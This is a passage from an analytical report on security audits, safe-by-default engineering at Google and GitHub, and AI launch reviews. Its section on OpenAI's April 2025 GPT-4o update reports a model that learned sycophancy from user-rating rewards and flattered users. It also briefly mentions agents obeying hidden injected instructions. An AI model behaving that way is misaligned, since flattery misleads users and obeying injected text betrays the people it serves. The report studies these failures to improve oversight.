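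In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted 938 breaches. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better in hospitals the researchers classed as substantive adopters than in symbolic adopters, which had the technology but had not built it into their work, a form of decoupling. The researchers inferred these labels from characteristics such as size, age and ownership, without observing staff, so many individual hospitals may be mislabeled. Still, an auditor with a list of installed products would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

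The most favourable figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the UK government that covers five basic protections, such as prompt software updates and limits on who has administrator access. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance. The protections may well account for some of that difference, since they are concrete and the difference is so large. But organisations choose whether to apply, and those that do are probably more careful in other ways. At the scheme's basic level, an organisation answers questions about its own systems, while at the higher level an assessor tests them. Comparing similar organisations at the two levels would help to show how much the testing adds.

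### The Delve allegations

Everything so far assumes that the auditor does the tests. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and other security certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of its customers accused it of helping companies obtain reports without those tests. The writer alleges that Delve supplied made-up evidence and drafted the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then signed with little checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

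Delve denies this, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The company says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposed fake evidence was standard templates. IANS also describes an analysis of leaked reports. It found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, and all 259 Type 2 reports contained the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

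Identical wording doesn't establish that nobody ran the tests, because auditors everywhere use standard paragraphs and a typing error in a template will appear in every copy. A more serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before the observation period ended, since no auditor can know in advance how a control will operate. Repeated sentences don't show when the conclusions were written, so settling that question would take evidence such as dated drafts and the auditors' working papers.

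DeepDelver's account of being a customer is revealing even if the wider accusations turn out to be wrong. The software reportedly offered ready-made board minutes, three ready-made security incidents and ten standard risks, which a customer could accept with a click. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. It had negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included. By this account, the company wanted a report quickly and cheaply, and accurate policies would have taken a week's work.

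The claims against Delve had consequences before anyone had proved them. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named three customers that said they were moving to rival services. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that the start-up investor Y Combinator had dropped Delve. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve's chief executive apologised for shortcomings during rapid growth and offered customers free new audits through a different network of auditors. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the certifications of Context AI, a start-up that later disclosed a security incident. Companies with excellent audits also have incidents, so this proves little about the reports. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing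 down* (2026) still described the claims against Delve as allegations.

Companies buying a SOC 2 audit have little reason to seek out a demanding auditor. A thorough examination costs more and turns up more failures, both unwelcome to a start-up whose customer only wants to see a report. The accounting firm KPMG warns in *Beyond the Checkbox* that pressure to obtain SOC 2 reports has brought in new tool providers and new auditors, and it urges security chiefs to look beyond the certificate. KPMG has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells the more expensive kind of audit, but the incentive it describes is real, and only customers who read the reports can counter it.

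### What an AI certificate covers

The best-known certificate for AI governance follows a different model. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, to which the start-up in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study was certified. The standard concerns an organisation's processes for managing AI, not its individual systems. The organisation decides which activities the certificate will cover, lists which of the standard's controls it applies, and gives reasons for leaving others out. An outside certifier reviews the documents, checks that staff follow them, and returns for shorter visits during the certificate's three-year term.

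A customer can learn less from this certificate than from a SOC 2 report, because the certificate names the organisation and the scope but doesn't list tests and their results. An organisation with a sound process for deciding which chatbots need a filter can meet the standard even if one team makes a poor decision. A review of management processes would also probably not reveal a technical fault like the one in Copilot's audit logs.

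The certificate can still be useful. A company with no inventory of its AI systems can't calculate coverage, and preparing for certification may force it to draw one up. Naming an owner for each system gives the governance team someone to contact. These steps change practice, though more at head office than in the code, and they help only if somebody then checks the systems in the inventory.

A company could also write AI safeguards into an ordinary SOC 2 examination, for instance by promising that every agent records its actions. This works well for logs and approvals, which either exist or don't, but much less well for a model's behaviour. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document once in every 1,000 attempts, an auditor who tries 25 attacks has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing it happen, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. Sampling methods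 that work for approvals, where a failure rate below 1 per cent may be tolerable, give almost no information about rare failures that an attacker can trigger repeatedly.

AI products also change faster than the reports about them. A Type 2 report for the calendar year reaches customers the following spring. If the product team replaced the underlying model in February, the test results from the previous June describe a system that no longer exists. Evidence about who can open a database stays accurate longer, because a new version usually keeps the same access rules. An audit of model behaviour is more useful if the auditor checks that the team reruns its tests after every significant change, and then repeats a few of those tests on the current version.

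### When an audit reaches the engineers

An outside audit gives an individual product team little reason to fear being caught. If an auditor samples 25 records out of 2,000, any one record has a 1.25 per cent chance of selection. In the earlier worked example, a team with a costly safeguard complied only once the chance of detection passed 44 per cent. The auditor can tell management roughly how often teams break a rule, but the sample is too small to deter a team deciding whether to break it this week. An audit therefore influences product teams mainly through their own managers. A failure in the report raises a team's chance of being caught if the company responds by checking every team, but not if it only sends a written reply.

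Who hires the auditor also matters, and an experiment on pollution audits provides unusually good evidence. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when this arrangement was changed for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other staff repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution.

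The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell whether the payment or the repeat measurements caused most of the effect. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of a chatbot. But the experiment is rare evidence that a more honest audit can change what the audited organisation does. A company can copy much of the design. The governance team, rather than the product team, can choose the reviewer and pay them from a central budget, and a second reviewer can repeat one examination in ten without warning.

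The kind of evidence an auditor examines probably matters as much as the auditor's independence. An auditor who relies on developers' descriptions of their code will repeat the kind of honest mistakes that the password studies found, while one who tests the safeguard itself can catch them.

In the example of the 200 chatbots, the auditor checked 25 installation records and found nothing wrong. The same auditor could instead list the chatbots from the company's bills for model use, which would include the division that management left out, then pick 25 at random and send each one a few requests that the filter should block. With 40 of the 200 unprotected, the chance that all 25 would pass is well under 1 per cent. A team can pass this test only if its filter works, and the test uses the same sample size and takes perhaps a day longer.

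## What happens when the platform makes the safe choice the default?

A company can also build a safeguard into the tools its product teams already use. Teams then get the protection without studying a standard or preparing for an audit, and they have to make an extra effort to avoid it. Google has used this approach for more than a decade to prevent two common flaws in web software, and it reports that both have almost disappeared from applications built on its main platform. None of the instructions or audits described so far achieved a similar result. But Google is reporting on itself, and the approach works only for properties that a tool can check.

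### Three strengths of default

The word "default" covers arrangements that leave people very different amounts of choice.

| Arrangement | Example | How a gap can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A default that users can switch off | Amazon's S3 storage service keeps new storage areas private | The owner makes one public |
| A requirement | GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, makes contributors set up a second login step | A contributor picks a weak method |
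| Removal of the unsafe option | Google's main database tools reject queries written as ordinary text | An expert approves an exception, or a team uses other tools |

All of these help with teams that are busy or have never heard of the rule. A default protects a team that does nothing, but a team that finds the safeguard too costly, like the one in the earlier worked example, can still turn it off. Defaults are therefore weakest where the safeguard is a nuisance. A requirement stops people from continuing until they comply, though they may do so with as little effort as possible. If the platform removes the unsafe option, the team's opinion of the rule hardly matters.

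One company may use all three for the same problem. In a 2024 overview of its security work, Google says that business customers can adjust many of its login defaults. It has automatically turned on a second login step for more than 400 million consumer accounts since 2021. Everyone in its own workforce must log in with a physical security key. Google has also removed preset passwords from its home devices, so buyers can't forget to change them. An employer can impose more inconvenience on its staff, including product teams, than on customers, who may leave.

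### How the build rejects an unsafe web page

Google's Safe Coding removes the unsafe option. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) explains how it works against cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack that runs the attacker's code in another person's browser.

Their example is a page that shows visitors the words they searched for. The page takes the search term from the web address and inserts it as markup, the language that tells a browser what to display. An attacker creates a link whose "search term" contains code and persuades someone to click it. The browser runs the code with the website's privileges, so the attacker can read private information that the victim's browser holds for that site.

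Companies used to rely on a rule telling developers to clean outside text before putting it on a page. In *Securing the Tangled Web*, Kern (2014) calls the flaws that result from skipping this step "deceptively simple in cause and remedy", but they are hard to prevent in large applications. Kern (2024) explains in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* that a large application can have hundreds of places where it passes data to the browser in a risky way. A mistake in one of them can expose the whole application. The text may also have come through a server and a database first, so the developer who displays it may not know whether a colleague has already cleaned it.

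Safe Coding first defines the property that the tools must guarantee, which here is that text from an outsider never runs as code on the page. Google then attaches this property to a type, which is a label for the kind of value a program is handling, such as a number or a piece of text. The compiler, which checks and translates the code, uses these labels to find mistakes. Google's type for markup that is safe to display is `SafeHtml`. A `SafeHtml` value is ordinary text underneath, but developers can't simply apply the label themselves.

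Developers can create a `SafeHtml` value only with functions that security engineers designed. One accepts only text that the developer wrote in the program's source code, which an attacker can't change. Another takes outside text and strips out anything that could run as code. A third fills the gaps in a fixed page template and cleans each inserted value according to where it will appear.

The interface comes next. Google provides functions for changing a page that accept only `SafeHtml`, and its compiler rejects the ordinary commands that accept any text. In simplified form, the search page changes like this:

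```
// The build rejects this line
results.innerHTML = searchTerm;

// The build accepts this one
setSafeHtml(results, SafeHtml.sanitize(searchTerm));
```

Engineers can't add code to Google's shared repository if it fails to compile, so the first version never reaches a user. The compiler only checks the type at the point of use, which is fast enough to do on every build. It doesn't need to trace where `searchTerm` came from, which is the hardest part of finding these flaws. Developers see the error while they are still writing the code, even earlier than the review comments that worked so well at Facebook. Where possible, the error message includes a corrected line.

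The approved functions don't cover every case. The one that cleans outside text removes all embedded code, including code the developer wanted. For unusual cases, Google provides a function that labels any text as safe without cleaning it, but the compiler rejects that function too until a security expert reviews the code and adds the file to a central list. The team has to request this exception, and the request leaves a record. The reviewer first checks that no approved function would work, and may ask the team to rearrange the code so that its safety is easier to judge.

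Developers can still evade the method on purpose, because the type checks in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, have gaps. Wang and colleagues publish a short trick that gets around them. The method is designed to prevent accidents and relies on ordinary code review to catch deliberate evasion. Wang and colleagues consider such evasion a negligible problem at Google, because the odd-looking code would stand out to the second engineer who reviewed it.

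Google uses the same design against SQL injection, the database attack that the approved payment-card scanners failed to detect. Its query functions accept only a type called `TrustedSqlString`, which has no function for adding arbitrary text. A developer who wants to include a customer's name in a query has to supply it separately as data, so the database never treats it as a command.

### Old code, exceptions and the central team

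Google made the XSS checks compulsory for all its JavaScript in early 2018. Much of the existing code broke the new rules, and halting every team's work until it had fixed its code would have been extremely disruptive, so Google automatically put the offending files on the exemption list and applied the checks to everything else. Engineers on some projects then rewrote the old code, sometimes with software that corrected many files at once, while those on other projects waited for normal development to replace it.

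Wang and colleagues report that by the end of 2020, fewer than 1 per cent of more than a million JavaScript files were exempt from even one of the checks. That is excellent coverage, but it could still leave several thousand files where the old mistakes were possible. The number of exempt files was falling even as Google banned more commands.

Exceptions could easily have piled up instead. Between October 2018 and February 2019, Google's reviewers received an average of just under eight requests a week, including many from a company-wide campaign to clean up old code. A company that approved eight a week and never closed any would have about 2,000 after five years. The list also exempts whole files, so a later edit to an exempt file might add a second unsafe command without triggering the same alarm. Unless someone is responsible for closing exceptions, the number of places where the safeguard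 doesn't apply will gradually grow.

Keeping the safe default in place appears to take little effort. After the clean-up campaign, developers asked roughly one question a week on Google's internal forum, while the company was receiving about 10,000 code submissions involving JavaScript each week. Kern reports that a small team of security engineers maintains the tools and supports many thousands of web developers. He describes the initial effort as modest too, but gives no figure. Product teams also did some of that initial work. On one product with a few tens of engineers working on the web interface, clearing most of the old violations took about a year.

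The case for building a safeguard centrally depends on how many products will share it. Suppose each product team would need three days to build a safeguard alone and half a day to adopt a shared version, which would take the central team 400 days to create. The company saves two and a half days per product, so it recovers the 400 days once 160 products adopt the shared version. A company with ten products would spend 400 days to save 25. It might still choose the shared version because specialists would build it better, or it could use someone else's. Google has published versions of its compiler checks and safe libraries that other developers can use.

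Having the tools is easier than getting every team to use them. Wang and colleagues list the conditions that kept Google's costs down, including compulsory code review, a single repository open to most engineers, and a shared build system. A similar rollout would have been much harder at the decentralised multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied. Even at Google, products such as Android and Chrome have their own development systems and need their own versions of the safeguards. A newly acquired company may have no such safeguards until it moves its code onto Google's systems.

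Sharing a safeguard also concentrates the risk, as in the earlier example of 100 teams relying on one filter. Kern accepts that some risk remains in these shared components, but argues that they change rarely and are small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. Nobody could examine several hundred applications that thoroughly. A repair to a shared component reaches every product at once, often without any work by the product teams.

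### What happened to Google's web flaws

The clearest before-and-after figures come from one Google product whose team adopted the method early and followed it strictly. Outsiders reported ten XSS flaws of the relevant type in the year before adoption, two during the year of adoption, and one in the year after. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as ten to one between the years before and after would occur about one time in 85. However, Wang and colleagues chose this product as their case study. A team may also be more willing to try a new method after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway.

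The company-wide evidence is less precise but harder to attribute to other causes. From 2018, these XSS flaws made up a steadily smaller share of the serious problems that outsiders reported. Google was introducing other protections during the same period, which could have caused the fall. But a growing proportion of the XSS flaws that people still found were in old code that didn't use the safe functions, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. A protection that helped old and new code equally would not have produced this pattern.

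Around 2014, according to Kern, a large application such as Gmail typically had tens of XSS flaws a year. By 2024, all the applications built on Google's protected frameworks together had a number in the low single digits. Google's overview from the same year reports that hundreds of complex applications together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. It also reports no SQL injection flaws in a decade across the hundreds of applications that use Google's main databases.

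These results are extraordinary, but they all come from Google employees describing Google's own work. Outsiders can't check how the company classified each report or which applications it counted. One reason to believe the figures is that Google pays outside researchers to find flaws in its products, and has paid millions of dollars for XSS reports alone. This gives skilled people a financial reason to look, which makes the near absence of findings much more convincing.

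The figures don't isolate the effect of the compiler checks, though, because Google's frameworks also switch on browser protections that can block an attack even if a flaw gets through the build. Researchers may be less likely to find or report a flaw that the browser makes useless. A company may still be right to copy the combination.

Results across Google's older products are good but less dramatic. The company reports that XSS flaws in its core products fell 90 per cent over a decade, partly because it added the protections to existing applications. Google Photos, which used the protected frameworks from the start, has never had a reported XSS flaw. The two figures measure different things, but they fit the general pattern that a safe default works best in products built with it from the start.

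### Android and the ageing of old flaws

Android, Google's operating system for phones, contains a lot of C and C++ code, so it is exposed to memory mistakes like the one forbidden by the rule "Do not access freed memory". Since about 2019, Android's developers have gradually shifted new code to languages that prevent such mistakes, including Java, Kotlin and Rust. Rust is the most important of these additions because it can replace C++ in the parts of the system that need speed and close control of the hardware. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each block of memory and rejects code that could use the block after the program has freed it.

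| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all reported Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given | Below 20% |

Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) provides most of the figures up to 2022. Google added the 2024 figures in September 2024. The latest share comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

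Most of Android's code was still in the older languages in 2024, so it may seem odd that the flaws fell so far. Google's explanation is that memory flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the share remaining after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

Google uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years for its own projects. At that rate, e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, of flaws remain after five years, so 1,000 flaws would fall to about 135. Data from other software suggests a slower decline, with about 29 per cent remaining. In both cases, flaws decline fastest if developers stop adding new ones, and a company can benefit without rewriting all its code.

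That is fortunate, since Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ in active use. In *Secure by Design*, Rebert and Kern (2024) expect large-scale rewrites to remain impractical. They recommend safe languages for new code and the riskiest old code, and gradual improvements to the rest. But other safeguards may not benefit from age in the same way. If a company launches a chatbot without a content filter, the chatbot will still lack one five years later unless someone adds it.

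While Android was adopting safe languages, its developers also introduced a memory allocator that makes flaws harder to exploit and did more automated testing of old code. Google acknowledges that correlation doesn't prove causation, but points out that other projects adopted similar tools without seeing the same shift in their flaws. The language change is probably the main cause, because the fall closely tracked the growth of safe languages in new code, but the other measures may well have contributed.

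The share of memory flaws fell partly because other flaws became more numerous. Between 2019 and 2022, Android's total stayed at around 20 reported flaws a month. The counts and percentages together imply that flaws of other kinds roughly doubled, from about 70 a year to about 150. Users were still better off, because memory flaws tend to be the most dangerous. In 2022 they were 36 per cent of the total but 86 per cent of those with the highest severity rating.

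The percentage is even less informative by itself in 2026, because the totals are much larger and a company that reports only a falling percentage could be hiding a rising number of memory-safety flaws. Google fixed 180 Android flaws in September (窓の杜, *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新*, 2026), 25 in October (窓の杜, *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性*, 2026) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, 2026). If a fifth of those 421 flaws involved memory safety, the three months would have produced about 84, nearly as many as the whole of 2022. The actual share may be lower, and the older and newer totals may not cover the same components. People may also be finding more of the flaws that were always there.

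The evidence for Rust itself is stronger. By late 2025, Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory flaw, fixed before release. Vander Stoep compares this rate of 0.2 per million lines with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. With only one flaw to estimate from, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.1 per million lines, but even that would be some 900 times lower than the rate in the C and C++ code. Researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code, although Google expects most flaws to be in new code.

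The near-miss happened in code where the developer had turned off some of Rust's checks. Rust allows this inside blocks marked `unsafe`, because an operating system sometimes has to do things the compiler can't verify. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. They work like the exceptions on Google's XSS list, but they are marked in the code itself, so reviewers know where to concentrate.

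Safe code was also less trouble. For medium and large changes, developers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but teams weren't assigned a language at random and may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it. If the saving is real, it removes the usual reason for resisting a safeguard, because both the engineering cost and the delay in the earlier formula would be lower for the safe version than for the unsafe one.

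Many of Android's remaining flaws are logic errors, where the code runs as written but the developer wrote the wrong rule, such as one that lets an app see information without the right permission. A platform can require every request to pass through a permission check, and Kern describes Google frameworks that do this. But it can't determine whether a junior employee should see the salary file, or whether a chatbot's advice is wise. Those decisions require someone who understands the product, so a default leaves the hardest judgements with the product team.

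### Defaults for developers outside the company

Google can change its employees' tools quickly, but a platform such as GitHub has to impose safeguards on developers who don't work for it. GitHub's main example is two-factor login, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. An attacker who steals a popular developer's account can put malicious code into software that thousands of companies use.

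Security experts had spent years encouraging people to use a second factor, as Rashid (2022) notes in *GitHub to Developers Turn on 2FA or Lose Access*. In May 2022, GitHub announced that by the end of 2023 it would require one from everyone who contributed code. It started with those whose accounts could do the most damage. By December 2022, the rule applied to maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependent packages, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022).

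GitHub extended the requirement to everyone else in groups, starting in March 2023. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) explains that contributors could postpone it for a week after the deadline, and then lost part of their access until they complied. The week began only when they next signed in, so GitHub could enforce the rule without giving people good reason to complain that they had returned from holiday to a restricted account.

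Nearly 95 per cent of the contributors who were required to set up two-factor authentication in 2023 did so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Among all active contributors, including those not yet subject to the rule, use rose by 54 per cent. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 40 in every 100 contributors to about 62. GitHub also received fewer requests for help, according to IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024), perhaps because the company had spent months making set-up easier.

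GitHub is again describing its own programme, but the requirement almost certainly caused most of the increase, because people who didn't comply would lose access to their accounts. The figures don't show how many account thefts the requirement prevented. GitHub could have estimated this by comparing thefts among contributors in the early groups with thefts among those not yet covered.

The protection a second factor gives depends on which kind people choose. Codes sent by text message can stop all automated attacks and 99 per cent of mass phishing, but only 66 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person, according to research that Google cites. In a year-long study with two universities, Google found no successful targeted phishing against people who used only physical security keys. Two contributors can therefore both meet GitHub's requirement while one is much safer than the other.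 GitHub has encouraged stronger methods, and an employer with more control over its staff can require them.

Some defaults for outside developers are easier to override. GitHub checks code for passwords and access keys as developers upload it to public projects, and blocks the upload if it recognises one. The developer can remove the key, or give a reason and upload the code anyway. Checking at this point makes sense because someone can copy an exposed key in seconds, and deleting it afterwards doesn't make it secret again. But the tool blocks only the kinds of key it recognises, and a developer in a hurry may dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm.

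Amazon's storage default has a similar weakness. Since April 2023, its S3 service has blocked public access to every new storage area until the owner changes the settings. Before that, a mistake in the settings could expose customer records to anyone on the internet. The change did not apply to existing storage areas, so customers still had to find and fix those themselves. Amazon can't remove the option to allow public access because some files, such as images on a public website, are meant to be open.

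A company should track how often people override defaults like these, and why, because the number of blocked uploads can be the same whether or not the default is working. If developers push through 5 per cent of blocked uploads and most of those turn out to contain harmless test keys, the default is working and the detector needs adjusting. If they push through half and many of the keys are real, users have learnt to click past the safeguard.

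## What makes a launch review binding?

Companies usually use a launch review to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release, because no platform default can settle that question. The review is binding if an adverse finding delays or changes a release even when someone with a deadline would rather go ahead.

For a review to prevent harm, the product has to reach the reviewers, they have to notice the fault, and the decision-maker has to act on their warning. Suppose 90 per cent of faulty products reach review, reviewers notice the fault in 70 per cent of those, and the company acts on 30 per cent of the warnings. The review then stops 19 per cent of faulty releases (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3). Better tests that let reviewers notice 90 per cent of faults would raise that to only 24 per cent, while acting on 90 per cent of the warnings, without better tests, would raise it to 57 per cent.

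### How OpenAI released a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through several layers of review.

OpenAI first tested the model on prepared questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff then spent time talking to it, in what they called "vibe checks". Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, mainly to track progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions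 with other users'. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. The prepared tests looked good, and the A/B users liked the model. No rule required OpenAI to stop the launch over the testers' doubts, so nobody needed a waiver to overrule them. In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision and doesn't name a person or committee.

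User approval was a poor check in this case because it had probably helped cause the fault. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learnt to win approval would pass even if its answers weren't good for users.

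An example with invented numbers shows how much weight a tester's vague doubt can deserve. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers say something feels off about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. A warning then raises the chance of a fault from 10 to 31 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.195), while no warning lowers it to 5 per cent. If users in A/B tests like 90 per cent of both faulty and sound updates, a good test result doesn't change the 31 per cent chance of a fault.

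Now suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and gives staff time to find and fix any fault, while releasing a faulty update does 10. Over 100 updates, releasing everything and delaying everything each do 100 units of harm. Delaying only the updates that testers doubt does 59.5, with 19.5 from the delays and 40 from the four faulty updates the testers miss. Acting on an unreliable hunch can therefore be much better than ignoring it, even though about two-thirds of the delayed updates would have been fine.

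OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, they changed its standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many users acted on bad advice in the meantime.

OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came only from testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers to get their feedback. These changes directly address the mistake, but OpenAI didn't specify who would weigh testers' doubts against users' satisfaction. The same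 executives could make the same decision under the new rule. Outsiders could tell that the rule binds them only if OpenAI later held a release after testers objected, despite good numbers.

Cases like that rarely become public, because a company has little reason to announce a product it didn't launch. The known cases therefore make reviews look weaker than they are. Microsoft's review of Copilot Cowork did lead to a new approval step before launch. More drastic delays have occurred during training. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems misbehaved. Both companies will evidently accept some delay for safety, but they slowed training after something had gone wrong, which is different from holding back a finished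 product because a reviewer objected.

### Who pays for a delay

Whether a warning stops a release depends partly on what the person deciding has to lose. In an invented example, a company loses ten times as much from a faulty release as from a delay, so it should delay an update if the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. A manager with a launch target may bear the full loss from a delay but only a tenth of the loss from a faulty release, and so be too reluctant to delay. A reviewer who gets blamed for every scandal is too inclined to delay.

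| Who decides | Personal cost of a delay | Personal cost of a faulty release | Delays if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears all the company's costs | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Manager with a launch target | 1 | 1 | 100%, so never |
| Reviewer blamed for harm | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |

The manager would release even the updates that testers doubt, while the reviewer would block even those that nobody doubts, because 5 per cent of them are still faulty. Giving reviewers an unconditional veto would therefore replace one bad incentive with another. It would be better to let the reviewer block a release, allow an appeal to someone responsible for both revenue and harm, and require that person to sign the decision. A signature prevents the decision from being attributed to an anonymous "we", as the GPT-4o decision was.

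Some of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had asked to delay a launch to fix a problem, and the manager in charge had refused. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali blames the rewards for launching quickly and argues that reviewers need formal authority as well as the ability to persuade. Some of her interviewees suggested bonuses for product teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. A bonus for cancellation would offset the loss from missing a launch, but it could also reward a team for starting a bad project, so the company would have to judge each case rather than pay for every cancellation.

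Microsoft has tied part of its senior executives' pay to security since 2024. This gives an incentive to the people who set deadlines, whereas a bonus for engineers leaves their managers' targets unchanged. The effect depends on what the company measures, since executives paid for completing security projects could earn that money without ever delaying an unsafe launch.

Research on workplace diversity offers some evidence that programs work better when particular people are responsible for them. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) combined federal workforce data on 708 private American workplaces, from 1971 to 2002, with a survey of their employment practices. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did least to increase the share of women and Black men in management, while mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when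 employers made someone responsible, such as a committee or dedicated staff, and training also worked better in those workplaces.

The comparison with AI safeguards is imperfect. Employers that appoint a committee may already be more committed, although the researchers followed the same workplaces over time. Employers can also count their managers every year, but nobody can count the harms that a cautious launch prevented. Responsibility will probably help most with safeguards whose coverage someone can measure. If a named manager must report each quarter how many chatbots have a working filter, their boss can question the number, whereas holding a manager responsible for "safe behaviour" is much harder.

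Customers can push a company toward safeguards or away from them. A company that skips a safeguard loses sales if business customers refuse to buy without evidence of it, although the SOC 2 market suggests that many of these customers settle for a report. Individual users may prefer the unsafe version, as they did in OpenAI's A/B test.

### Promises that a company interprets for itself

The law can give reviewers some of the authority they lack, because a reviewer who can point to a legal duty has a stronger case than one who says that something feels off. Ahlawat and colleagues found that AI ethics staff made progress by presenting their work as preparation for regulation or as quality assurance. This helped with problems that fit either description but left staff with little to say about others.

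California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A launch that breaks the company's own framework can therefore break the law, which gives company lawyers a reason to side with the reviewer. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, so the law may discourage companies from making specific promises.

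The $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic was planning to go public in 2026 at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The fine is one two-millionth of that. Bad publicity is a greater threat, since the company devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures. Investors who worry about a scandal could strengthen a reviewer's position, though they would also lose money from a long delay.

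A rule's force also depends on who decides whether it applies. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including a section on the risk that AI might automate much of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

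This was a disagreement about uncertain evidence, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. It still reveals a weakness in safety policies that rely on thresholds. A company can promise strict precautions above a certain level and honestly believe that its model is just below it, particularly if crossing the line would be expensive. A prosecutor would have trouble proving a violation if experts with inside access could only call it plausible. A company could reduce this problem by stating in advance how it will handle unclear evidence, for instance by applying the stricter rule until someone shows the model is below the threshold.

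Voluntary testing is even easier to avoid. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). A company may have a good reason to refuse, but a review it can decline is not binding, however capable the testers are.

### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

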